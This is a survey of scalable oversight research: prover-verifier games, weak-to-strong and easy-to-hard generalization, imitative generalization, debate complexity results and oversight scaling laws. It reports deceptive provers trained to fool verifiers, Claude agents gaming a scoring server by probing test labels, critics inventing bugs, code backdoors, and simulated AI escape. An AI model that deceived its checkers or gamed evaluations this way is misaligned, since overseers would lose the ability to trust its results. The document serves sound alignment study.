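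The goal is a version of completeness and soundness. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x is correct and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's verdict. With h as the helpful prover, the conditions are:

- Completeness: c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every problem x.
- Soundness: for every prover s of the same kind as h and every problem x, if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

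Completeness here requires the prover to be both correct and convincing. Soundness covers only provers of the same kind, because the overseer wants to know whether to trust a system of a certain size and training. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions can hold if and only if the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then gives its best response. The proof assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Language models don't fit that assumption, and training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

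The success of training depended on how the prover was rewarded. In the version that worked best, the prover lost a point for any solution that scored below the average of its batch, even if the solution suited its role. Training went worse under a simpler rule, which gave a fixed penalty to solutions that didn't suit the role and otherwise used the verifier's score as the reward. The researchers suspect that under this rule the two provers settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

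### What human checkers gained, and what it cost

The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training new deceptive provers in three ways. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Two of the three kept working until a later round when the verifier was trained with only a thousandth.

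Over successive rounds, the human contractors also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, although no people took part in the training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. The deceptive prover improved too, and contractors caught fewer of its mistakes in later rounds, but the evidence for this comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

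The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. One way to avoid it would be to let the model reason in any form and then write a separate justification for the reader. With a sound verifier, it doesn't matter how the prover found the answer. Process supervision can't allow a separate justification so easily, because it works only if the written steps are the ones that produced the result.

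The size of the verifier limits the method. Results were similar when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. The solutions were also hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If the pattern is real, developers would have to find a suitable verifier for each new model, and people, whose abilities are fixed, would eventually be too weak to serve as verifiers.

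The experiment also used easy problems with an answer key, which both players needed for training. Its most encouraging result was that explanations written for a small model also became clearer to people. It is unknown whether this would happen with a research plan, which has no answer key. A hurried contractor and a small model may miss similar things in a word problem but different things in an argument about drug safety.

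### Does valuable work fit a checkable form?

All these methods assume that useful answers have short certificates, and that the required form doesn't exclude the best answers. An obvious objection is that most valuable work can't take such a form. A company deciding whether to enter a new market, or a hospital deciding which patients should receive a scarce drug, wants a judgement about an uncertain world and about what matters, which no axioms can settle. Even some precise questions are unlikely to have a short certificate. For example, to show that a move in Go is the best one, a player would have to deal with every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on to the end of the game.

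One reply is that only part of the work has to be checkable. In the report example, formalization reduced the number of claims needing human judgement from 1,024 to 24. A plan to enter a new market contains calculations, quotations and code, many of which tools can check exactly. This saves effort, but the remaining parts often decide whether the plan is any good, and a reader who sees 1,000 verified claims may trust the other 24 too readily.

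For informal subjects, Kirchner and colleagues relax the requirements. They ask only that the prover is usually right, that the verifier accepts most of its correct solutions, and that the verifier rarely accepts wrong ones from attackers with limited training. Courts do something similar when they publish written reasons that others can examine. Relaxing the requirements extends the method to far more kinds of work, but it gives up the guarantee that made Lean attractive. A verifier that resists limited attackers may still accept wrong solutions from a more capable prover.

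Both replies are reasonable, but accepting both means accepting much of the objection. The strongest guarantees apply to mathematics and to software with a precise specification, which are valuable but narrow domains. Better translation into formal languages will extend the guarantees to more problems, but it can't produce a specification where people haven't decided what they want.

Requiring a strict form can also exclude an excellent answer that its author can't justify in that form. An AI system might correctly predict that a bridge will fail, based on its resemblance to thousands of earlier designs, but the warning would be rejected if the system had no argument that a small verifier could follow. Kirchner and colleagues could measure the legibility tax because they knew the right answers. On questions that nobody can answer independently, a developer would see only the answers that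 passed the check and would not know how many better ones the requirement had excluded.

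## Training on trusted data and relying on the model to generalize

The fifth family of methods relies on how the model generalizes from the labels it gets, without changing the judge or the form of the answer. If a model correctly predicts a bridge's collapse but can't justify the warning, a verifier gives it no credit, but these methods could still draw on the model's knowledge.

In weak-to-strong generalization, the overseer labels every kind of case but gets some labels wrong. In easy-to-hard generalization, the overseer labels only the cases they find easy, and all of those labels are correct. For example, an overseer checking long reports might label every claim and make mistakes on the technical ones, or label only the claims they can look up.

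Both approaches depend on a model being able to improve beyond its judge's ability to tell good from bad. Their supporters argue that a model trained on vast amounts of text may already know which claims are true, so the labels only have to show it what the overseer wants it to report, not teach it the subject. Distillation in iterated amplification also trains a model on another system's answers, but there the teacher is more capable than the student.

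### Measuring how much weak labels recover

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small language model. Their experiments ran as follows:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the weak supervisor label new examples, with its usual mistakes.
3. Train a much larger model, the student, on these labels.
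4. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 20/30, or 0.67. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

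An overseer who is right 98% of the time gives about 20 wrong verdicts on the report of 1,024 claims. If a student trained on correct labels would make no mistakes, a student trained on the overseer's labels with a PGR of 0.67 would give about 7 wrong verdicts.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The models answered 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, solved chess puzzles, and predicted which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred, as a reward model does in RLHF.

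| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | An extra loss term that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the weakest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when the models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
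| Preferences between answers | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, though nothing in the training procedure guaranteed this. But the method did worst at predicting human preferences, the task closest to its intended use. The researchers concluded that RLHF without further techniques would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They did not explain why preferences were so much harder than the language questions.

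A positive PGR also doesn't show that the labels helped. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without any extra training. They still outscored their supervisors because they had started out better at the puzzles.

### Learning the task or learning the supervisor

A student can fit weak labels either by doing the task or by predicting what the supervisor would answer. With unlimited data and training, the student would learn to predict the supervisor's answers, because only that fits the labels perfectly, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would fall to zero. In practice, training ends long before that. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the preference task often peaked before the student had seen every example once, then declined as the student learned the supervisor's errors. On the language questions,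 stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but finding the peak requires ground-truth labels.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. One explanation is that the larger model already has the correct concept, which is the easiest thing for training to strengthen. Burns and colleagues found some support for this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. A probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original model. After the model had trained on weak labels, a new probe trained on correct labels was right 78% of the time, so the faulty labels had made the right answers easier to read out of the network. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

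The auxiliary confidence loss tries to strengthen this tendency. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability of "yes", w the supervisor's, and h the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Training then minimizes

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h),

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when f equals its target. This is the same as training f towards the single target (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9, and α is 0.75. Ordinary training would pull the student down to 0.3. With the extra term, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student largely keeps its opinion. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the labels have most influence at the beginning.

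With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made small students slightly worse. The loss reinforces the student's confident mistakes, so it helps only if a student that disagrees with its supervisor is usually right. It also requires a rough estimate of how often the answer is "yes". The researchers had balanced their datasets, so they set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch were "yes". They say this is practical only when there are few possible answers.

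They also tried training only on labels the supervisor was confident about, which makes the problem more like easy-to-hard generalization. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the correct answer is still the most common label for every kind of question, so a student with enough data fits the labels best by learning the correct answers. If the overseer instead accepts every false claim that comes with a citation, the student fits the labels best by accepting those claims too.

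Burns and colleagues tested this difference by holding the accuracy of the labels fixed and changing the pattern of errors. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. When the supervisor used a subset of the activations available to the student, the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

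In a more extreme test, every question included an added sentence stating the supervisor's answer. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it dropped from around 0.8 on the original questions to 0.046.

Human overseers may be easier for a model to imitate than small language models are. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, since they learn from human writing, while nothing in the pretraining of today's models teaches them to imitate a smaller model. Burns and colleagues consider this one of the two main reasons their results may be too optimistic. The other is that the student had probably seen people discuss similar questions, which made the knowledge easy to bring out, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text.

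A small experiment on images partly addresses the second concern. The student had learned only from unlabeled images, and its supervisor was AlexNet, an older network that classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student reached 64.2%, compared with a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out a skill that the student never saw anyone demonstrate, though classifying photographs is a task that people do well.

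A student can have a high PGR and still repeat the overseer's systematic errors. In the report example, suppose one in ten of the overseer's mistakes is systematic. A student that copies only the systematic mistakes gives about 2 wrong verdicts instead of 20, for a PGR of 0.9. The overseer would not find these mistakes by checking the student's work, because the overseer makes them too. A developer who then trained another model to satisfy this student would reward that model for the false claims the student wrongly accepts.

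### What the student fails to copy

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to copy. They study models that predict numbers and measure error as an average squared difference, written d. Their main result is

d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor).

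The last term, the misfit, is the disagreement between the student and the supervisor that remains after the student has trained on the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 25 and the misfit is 9, the student's error is at most 16.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the functions the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if developers train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network. Second, the correct function must be in the set. Third, the student must match the supervisor as closely as the set allows over all possible questions, not just a sample.

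Picturing a room helps explain the proof in its simplest case. The floor is everything the student can learn, the truth is a point on the floor, and the supervisor is a lamp hanging above the floor. Training moves the student to the point on the floor closest to the lamp, which is directly below it. If the lamp hangs 3 metres up and the student ends up 4 metres from the truth, the squared distance from the lamp to the truth is 9 + 16 = 25 by Pythagoras' theorem. Training removes the 9 because the student can't leave the floor. The 16 remains because it is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, and the student copies all of it.

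This agrees with the experiments on easily copied errors. A student that can reproduce its supervisor exactly has no misfit, so it doesn't improve on the supervisor. A more flexible student isn't automatically safer, because it can more easily represent the supervisor's mistakes as well as the truth.

Charikar and colleagues show that a similar inequality, with extra error terms, holds if the student can only approximate the truth or sees a limited number of examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the assumption of a convex set that contains the truth, but then guarantees a gain only if a leftover term is small. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds for classification and concludes that the supervisor must be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train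 for too long.

Developers could measure the misfit without ground truth, but it would not be enough as a safety check. A large misfit guarantees a large improvement, and the final error could still be large. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor whose error minus misfit is smallest, but measuring the supervisor's error requires knowing the correct answers.

### Correct labels on easy cases

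Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied models that see correctly labelled easy examples but no hard ones. They used school science questions, high-school and college questions in mathematics and science, general-knowledge questions that combine several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They divided these into easy and hard by several measures, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their main model was Llama-2-70B. In many tests, it saw only eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

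They measured success by the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three scores in SGR come from the same model on hard questions, after it has seen easy examples, no examples or hard examples. SGR's baseline is therefore the strong model's score without examples, whereas PGR's is the weak supervisor's score. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% without training, 85% after easy examples and 90% after hard ones. PGR would be 0.83, but SGR would be only 0.67, because the model already outscores the supervisor without any labels.

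Easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. On the science questions, easy and hard examples in the prompt worked equally well. Training on easy data even gave better results on hard college questions when hard labels were less reliable, with 20% of them wrong compared with 10% of easy labels. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, regardless of how difficult the question is.

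The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had memorized some test questions. They also warn that the results may not extend to problems like unsolved scientific questions, which nobody can label reliably.

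Burns and colleagues had a less encouraging result on chess. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without that training, and sometimes slightly worse. The two studies measured different things, since the chess study compared easy training with no training and the other compared it with hard training. But the chess result suggests that training on easy cases can shift a model towards whatever works on them. For example, a model that learns to judge short programs by reading them line by line may miss a security flaw that arises only from how a thousand files interact.

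### Labels from the model itself

If the knowledge is already there, the overseer's labels may be unnecessary. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels that fit together according to the model itself, a method they call internal coherence maximization. The version for large datasets works as follows:

1. The pretrained model labels every example.
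2. A program resolves contradictions, such as answer A being better than B and B better than A.
3. It divides the examples into groups. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the others and then relabels that group.
4. The program resolves any new contradictions, merges the groups, trains the model on the updated labels, and repeats from step 3.

A label that the rest of the dataset doesn't support tends to change, so the labels become easier to predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and related methods have matched training on correct labels. The paper attributes this to regularization, a preference for simple and consistent answers. It proves that such self-improvement works if the pretrained model's expectations already approximate the subject well, and notes that the process does involve supervision if one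 counts pretraining.

More than one concept can produce coherent labels. Labeling medical claims by what most doctors believed in 1950 might be about as coherent as labeling them by whether they are true. A label-free method avoids copying a particular overseer's mistakes, but it may still reproduce a consistent error in the text the model learned from. It also gives the overseer no way to specify which answer they wanted.

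### Claude agents look for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic described an automated search for ways to learn from weak labels. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the study, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details. The supervisor was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, much like the task on which Burns and colleagues got their worst results.

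Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, one of them a form of label-free elicitation, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the supervisor is wrong in different circumstances and corrects its labels accordingly. Suppose the student initially gives answer A a 20% chance of being the better one, and the supervisor picks A. If the supervisor picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it's worse, Bayes' rule puts the chance that A is better at

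(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.30.

The student trains on this 30% instead of the supervisor's verdict. The method then uses the trained student to improve the error estimates and repeats the process. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, first looks inside the student for a pattern that separates true from false, without using any labels. It then uses the weak labels to identify which side is true, and they only need to be right more often than not.

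The agents' score of 0.97 warrants some caution, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Some worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student. Anthropic says it disqualified entries that gamed the task.

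Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, after the researchers adjusted its settings but not its design. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. At production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student, the gain was half a percentage point, which could have been chance. According to the full account, that trial used the method that corrects labels with Bayes' rule, whose PGR was 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method. The trial therefore doesn't show how the 0.97 method would do at that scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to the way they extracted the large model's judgments, which gave a signal too weak to correct the labels.

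The study shows that the poor 2023 results on preferences can be improved on, at least for small models. But the search depended on correct labels at every step, and nobody can supply such labels for work that people can't judge. Anthropic hopes that a method found on checkable tasks will also work on uncheckable ones, which would be another case of easy-to-hard generalization.

### Imitative generalization

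All these methods rely on how the network itself extends what it learned. With imitative generalization, people would decide how to extend it instead. Paul Christiano proposed the idea as "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes described a simplified version in 2021.

Barnes's example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky stands on snow. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that it is any dog above a patch of white pixels. Both rules fit the photos equally well, but only the first works for a husky on grass. People find the first rule far more plausible, even if they have never seen a husky.

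The procedure searches for a set of instructions, z, that maximizes

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that people following them would give photo x its correct label y. The sum covers all the labelled photos. People then use the best instructions to label new photos, including huskies on grass, and a model learns to imitate those labels. The model trains on human answers to the same kind of photo it will later see, so it never has to generalize to an unfamiliar kind by itself. There are millions of candidate instructions, too many for people to evaluate, so other models learn to predict people's judgements.

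For a superhuman model, z would have to contain everything relevant that the model has learned from more data than anyone could read. Written instructions might be far too long, and they would miss the visual habits that people use to recognise dogs but can't put into words. Barnes considered making z a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do. But a note could label a snow detector as a husky detector, and the network would still predict every training photo correctly. To catch the error, people would have to notice that the detector ignores ears and fur. *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that Christiano presented the idea at a very high level, with many details still to work out. Barnes called it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

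### A leap of faith

All the methods in this family except imitative generalization assume that the model already has the intended concept and learns to apply it more easily than it learns to imitate the labeller. The evidence for this is good on some tasks. Ten easy examples could not have taught Llama-2 college physics, so it must have had the knowledge already. But how strongly training favours the concept over imitation depends on how predictable the labeller is, and a more capable model may both know the subject better and predict the labeller better.

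Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments, has objected that relying on generalization is a leap of faith where no one can check the results. An overseer who reads a critique or judges a debate has some evidence about the answer in question. With generalization alone, the evidence, including every PGR in the literature, comes from other questions whose answers are known.

Developers could rely less on untested generalization by withholding the labels of hard cases that experts have settled and checking whether a model trained on easier cases gets them right. Burns and colleagues also list signs of good generalization that require no ground truth. The model should be able to disagree with wrong labels, its answers should be consistent across related questions, and bringing out the concept shouldn't require large changes to the network. They see their approach as complementary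 to better supervision, which would improve the labels themselves.

None of these signs can rule out a model that has learned to predict a thoughtful but mistaken expert. Such a model's answers would differ from careless labels, be consistent and score well on every question that experts have settled. Burns and colleagues also assume that the pretrained model has no long-term goals, and so no reason to behave well only where somebody can check. If that assumption is wrong, good results on checkable questions are weak evidence of how the model behaves on the rest.

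It is also unclear whether the concept that training brings out would remain reliable if another model were trained to satisfy it. In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how well their student models predicted preferences, but did not train another model to earn high scores from those students. A policy might learn to exploit the students' errors, as it can with any reward model, and this family of methods has no critic or verifier to catch it.

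## The five families compared: assumptions and borderline cases

The table lists what each family takes for granted. Process supervision counts as decomposition here.

| Family | Assumption about the task | Assumption about the AI | Assumption about the overseer | Overseer's work as the task grows | If an assumption fails | A test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | It splits into parts that people can judge separately | It answers subquestions honestly | They split the task well and combine the answers without adding many errors | Grows with the number of parts, unless a model takes them over | Often hidden, since a missing part leaves no trace | Plant omissions in reports, and let each worker see only one part |
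| Debate | Lies are harder to defend than to expose | The honest debater can find the flaw | They judge the last disputed point correctly | Hardly grows, since doubling the task adds one exchange | Hidden, since an obfuscated argument looks sound | Train debaters to win on questions whose flaws are known but hard to find |
| Assisted evaluation | Flaws are easy to confirm once someone points them out | The critic notices and states flaws that the other system makes | They check the critic instead of believing it | Grows with the number of flagged passages | False alarms show, missed flaws don't | Score evaluators on natural errors that the critic misses |
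| Checkable answers | Good answers have short justifications | It can write them in the required form | They specify what they really want | Grows with the specification, not with the proof | A missing proof shows, a wrong specification doesn't | Have experts compare specifications with intentions, and count the correct answers that the check rejects |
| Generalization from trusted data | Trusted cases resemble hard ones in the ways that matter | It already has the right concept | Their mistakes are hard to imitate | Stays the same | Hidden | Train on human labels with systematic errors, then test on hard cases that experts have settled |

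The families that reduce the overseer's work the most also require the most from the AI. If the report grows from 1,024 claims to 1,048,576, an overseer who checks every claim has 1,024 times as much work, while a debate needs 20 halvings instead of 10 and still ends with one check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the same reduction in formal protocols with one prover or two debaters, where a program does most of the verifying and needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim. But in a debate, the AI challenger still has to find the false claim among more than a million.

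Overseers notice false alarms because they waste time, and missing proofs because the answer doesn't pass. Nothing alerts them when a critic overlooks a flaw or a specification leaves out a requirement. Every test in the last column therefore needs ground truth, and developers using any of the five families have to assume that the results carry over to questions without it, although this assumption is more explicit in generalization methods.

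The best choice also depends on the task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that evidence from mathematics favours process reward models when people can verify the answers to individual steps, but open-ended work by AI agents often has no such steps.

### What the proposals could achieve with perfect play

In 2020, Evan Hubinger compared the proposals by the hardest problems they could solve in theory. He replaced the human with a polynomial-time program H, as in the proof that debate reaches PSPACE. A proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes any perfectly trained model answer correctly. His updated list of the class each proposal reaches is in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

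| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitation of the overseer |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by a computer at all, given enough time | Amplification and market making with pointers |

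Pointers let H refer to an object too large to read and look up small parts of it.

Suppose H uses amplification to find out how a computation of 2^100 steps ends. To work out step i, H asks the model for the state after step i − 1 and the contents of a few memory cells, then applies one simple rule. The number of the last step has only 31 digits, so every question is short. Because H knows the starting state, a model that always gives the answer H would give with its help must be right about step 1, then step 2, and so on to the end.

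No real model could match H on 10^30 questions. A model that followed the steps and erred once in a trillion times would make about 10^18 mistakes. One reader objected that nobody can build a machine that solves such problems, so arguments about perfectly trained models don't show that real ones are safe. Hubinger agreed that the arguments don't necessarily carry over, but thought this only meant that a proposal also needs guarantees for imperfect models. P is also a rough stand-in for human ability. People can solve a small puzzle of a type that is hard in general, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P.

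The list reflects only what Hubinger and others had managed to prove, so its order does not rank the proposals, and each might reach a higher complexity class. Hubinger's first version of the list put amplification and recursive reward modelling in PSPACE, the same class as debate. He moved them to EXP after finding a better proof, though the proposals themselves had not changed.

Weak-to-strong generalization is not on the list. Under perfect play it would look useless, because a perfectly trained student would only imitate its supervisor and so could solve only problems in P.

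*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* compares proposals on four other measures. Outer alignment is whether the training objective is the right one, and inner alignment is whether the trained model pursues it. The other two concern competitiveness, meaning whether developers can afford the training and whether the resulting system performs as well as its rivals. Complexity classes are mainly relevant to outer alignment.

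### Measuring several protocols on one scale

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They gave models Elo ratings, as in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is E_O and the system's is E_S, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_S − E_O)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as the system has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and estimated how skill in four games rises with general ability. The table shows the predicted success of an overseer whose general rating is 400 points lower than the system's.

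| Game | Overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find out whether a program contains a hidden backdoor | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's lead comes mostly from the scoring. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The prediction for debate is only 1.7 points better than random guessing. The study also compares situations more than methods, because only debate belongs to one of the five families. In Backdoor Code, for example, the overseer reviews the program without help.

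The trends are more useful than the percentages. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful against them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, though those backdoors were no harder to detect.

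The predictions also cover nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose skill in the game rises as fast as general ability for both roles, and the target system is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game. Direct oversight succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, the gap in the game is 50 points at each stage, so each stage succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With two models in between, all three stages succeed 16% of the time. These calculations treat the stages as independent. The systems in the experiments tried to defeat oversight only because their prompts told them to.

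Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers shouldn't compare protocols by the judge's accuracy, because a judge can be accurate without overseeing anything. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argues for the answer it chooses, a judge who always accepts its argument would be right on more than 90% of the paper's mathematics problems.

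Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives a false answer after the system has argued for that answer. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

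The experiment used 100 grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the systems arguing to it were DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Claude 3.5, each with and without a calculator. On a variant of the measure that runs from −2 to 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge scored 1.24 alone and 1.23 after reading one argument, which stands in for RLHF. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The scores imply that the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81% alone and 85% after a debate, which is a small gain.

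Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that consultancy did so badly because questioning the consultant leaves the judge open to manipulation. The prompts could also explain it. The consultants' prompt said that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The systems that made a single argument received the debaters' prompt, which said that an opponent would argue the other side.

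Both studies used models as judges, and Carro and colleagues found that people and weaker models respond differently to debate. Carro and colleagues also wrote ten specific questions on each of ten topics, so that a false general view of a topic makes the false answer to each question more plausible. An experimenter could use these questions for a fairer comparison, to see which protocol best corrects an overseer who starts out wrong. Neither study tested decomposition, formal proofs or training on trusted data, so there is no common scale for the five families.

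### Placing the borderline proposals

Most doubtful cases can be settled by assigning the method to the family whose change is supposed to make the verdict or training signal better than the overseer's unaided judgement.

Iterated amplification splits questions, but its distillation step relies on the model to generalize from the answers. It still belongs with decomposition, because only the splitting makes the answers better than the overseer's own. Distillation reduces the work needed to produce them, and every method that trains a model relies on some such generalization.

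*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* groups recursive reward modelling with amplification as a way to break evaluation into simpler problems, while *Trustworthy Agentic AI* emphasises the chain of learned evaluators. Recursive reward modelling counts as assisted evaluation here because at each stage a person judges the whole output with an assistant's help. If the person only combined the assistants' verdicts on separate parts, it would count as decomposition.

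A single critique resembles a one-move debate, and Elasky and colleagues found that it provides most of debate's benefit. The critic is a debater if it earns more when the judge rejects the answer, and an assistant if it earns more for accurate or useful criticism. Bob, the critic in Google DeepMind's training experiment, was a debater in the main runs and an assistant in the runs that rewarded correct verdicts. By the same rule, the untrained critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues were assistants, although the paper calls the method debate. The distinction matters because the two rewards encourage different faults. Critics trained to win learned to attack correct answers, while CriticGPT, trained on people's ratings, tended to list bugs that didn't exist.

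Prover-verifier games belong with checkable answers rather than debate, although they also set AI systems against each other and *Calibrating Conservatism* lists them next to debate. The verifier scores each solution without reading an opponent's objection to it, and the deceptive prover only helps to train the verifier. Elasky and colleagues also separate these games from debate, because the games train for readable reasoning rather than true conclusions.

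In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept debate's two speakers but removed the competition between them. Two models that have given different answers look for the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, either can adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then reads the discussion and decides. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. Since neither model gains from the other's defeat, the method is assisted evaluation with two assistants.

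The 13-point gain is weaker evidence about oversight than it seems. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which both models agree, even if it is wrong, and show that accuracy then depends much more on the models than on the judge. Such a judge is close to the one who believes everything. The researchers also assume that the models reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would undermine debate just as much. But debate was proposed for that case, and some of its proofs cover a dishonest debater much stronger than the honest one.

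In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's work, and the stronger model revises it and then trains on the improved behaviour. No evaluator uses the critique to judge the work. The weak model only has to suggest a useful change, and the stronger one has to be able to make it. The method is therefore a form of weak-to-strong generalization that uses critiques instead of labels.

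### Disputes over two names

Some researchers object to listing weak-to-strong generalization as a method because they see the experimental setup as a model of the oversight problem, useful for testing methods. Others use the name for the phenomenon of a student learning what a weaker teacher was trying to show. A technique could exploit this phenomenon, but it would have to specify how people label the data and how the student uses the labels.

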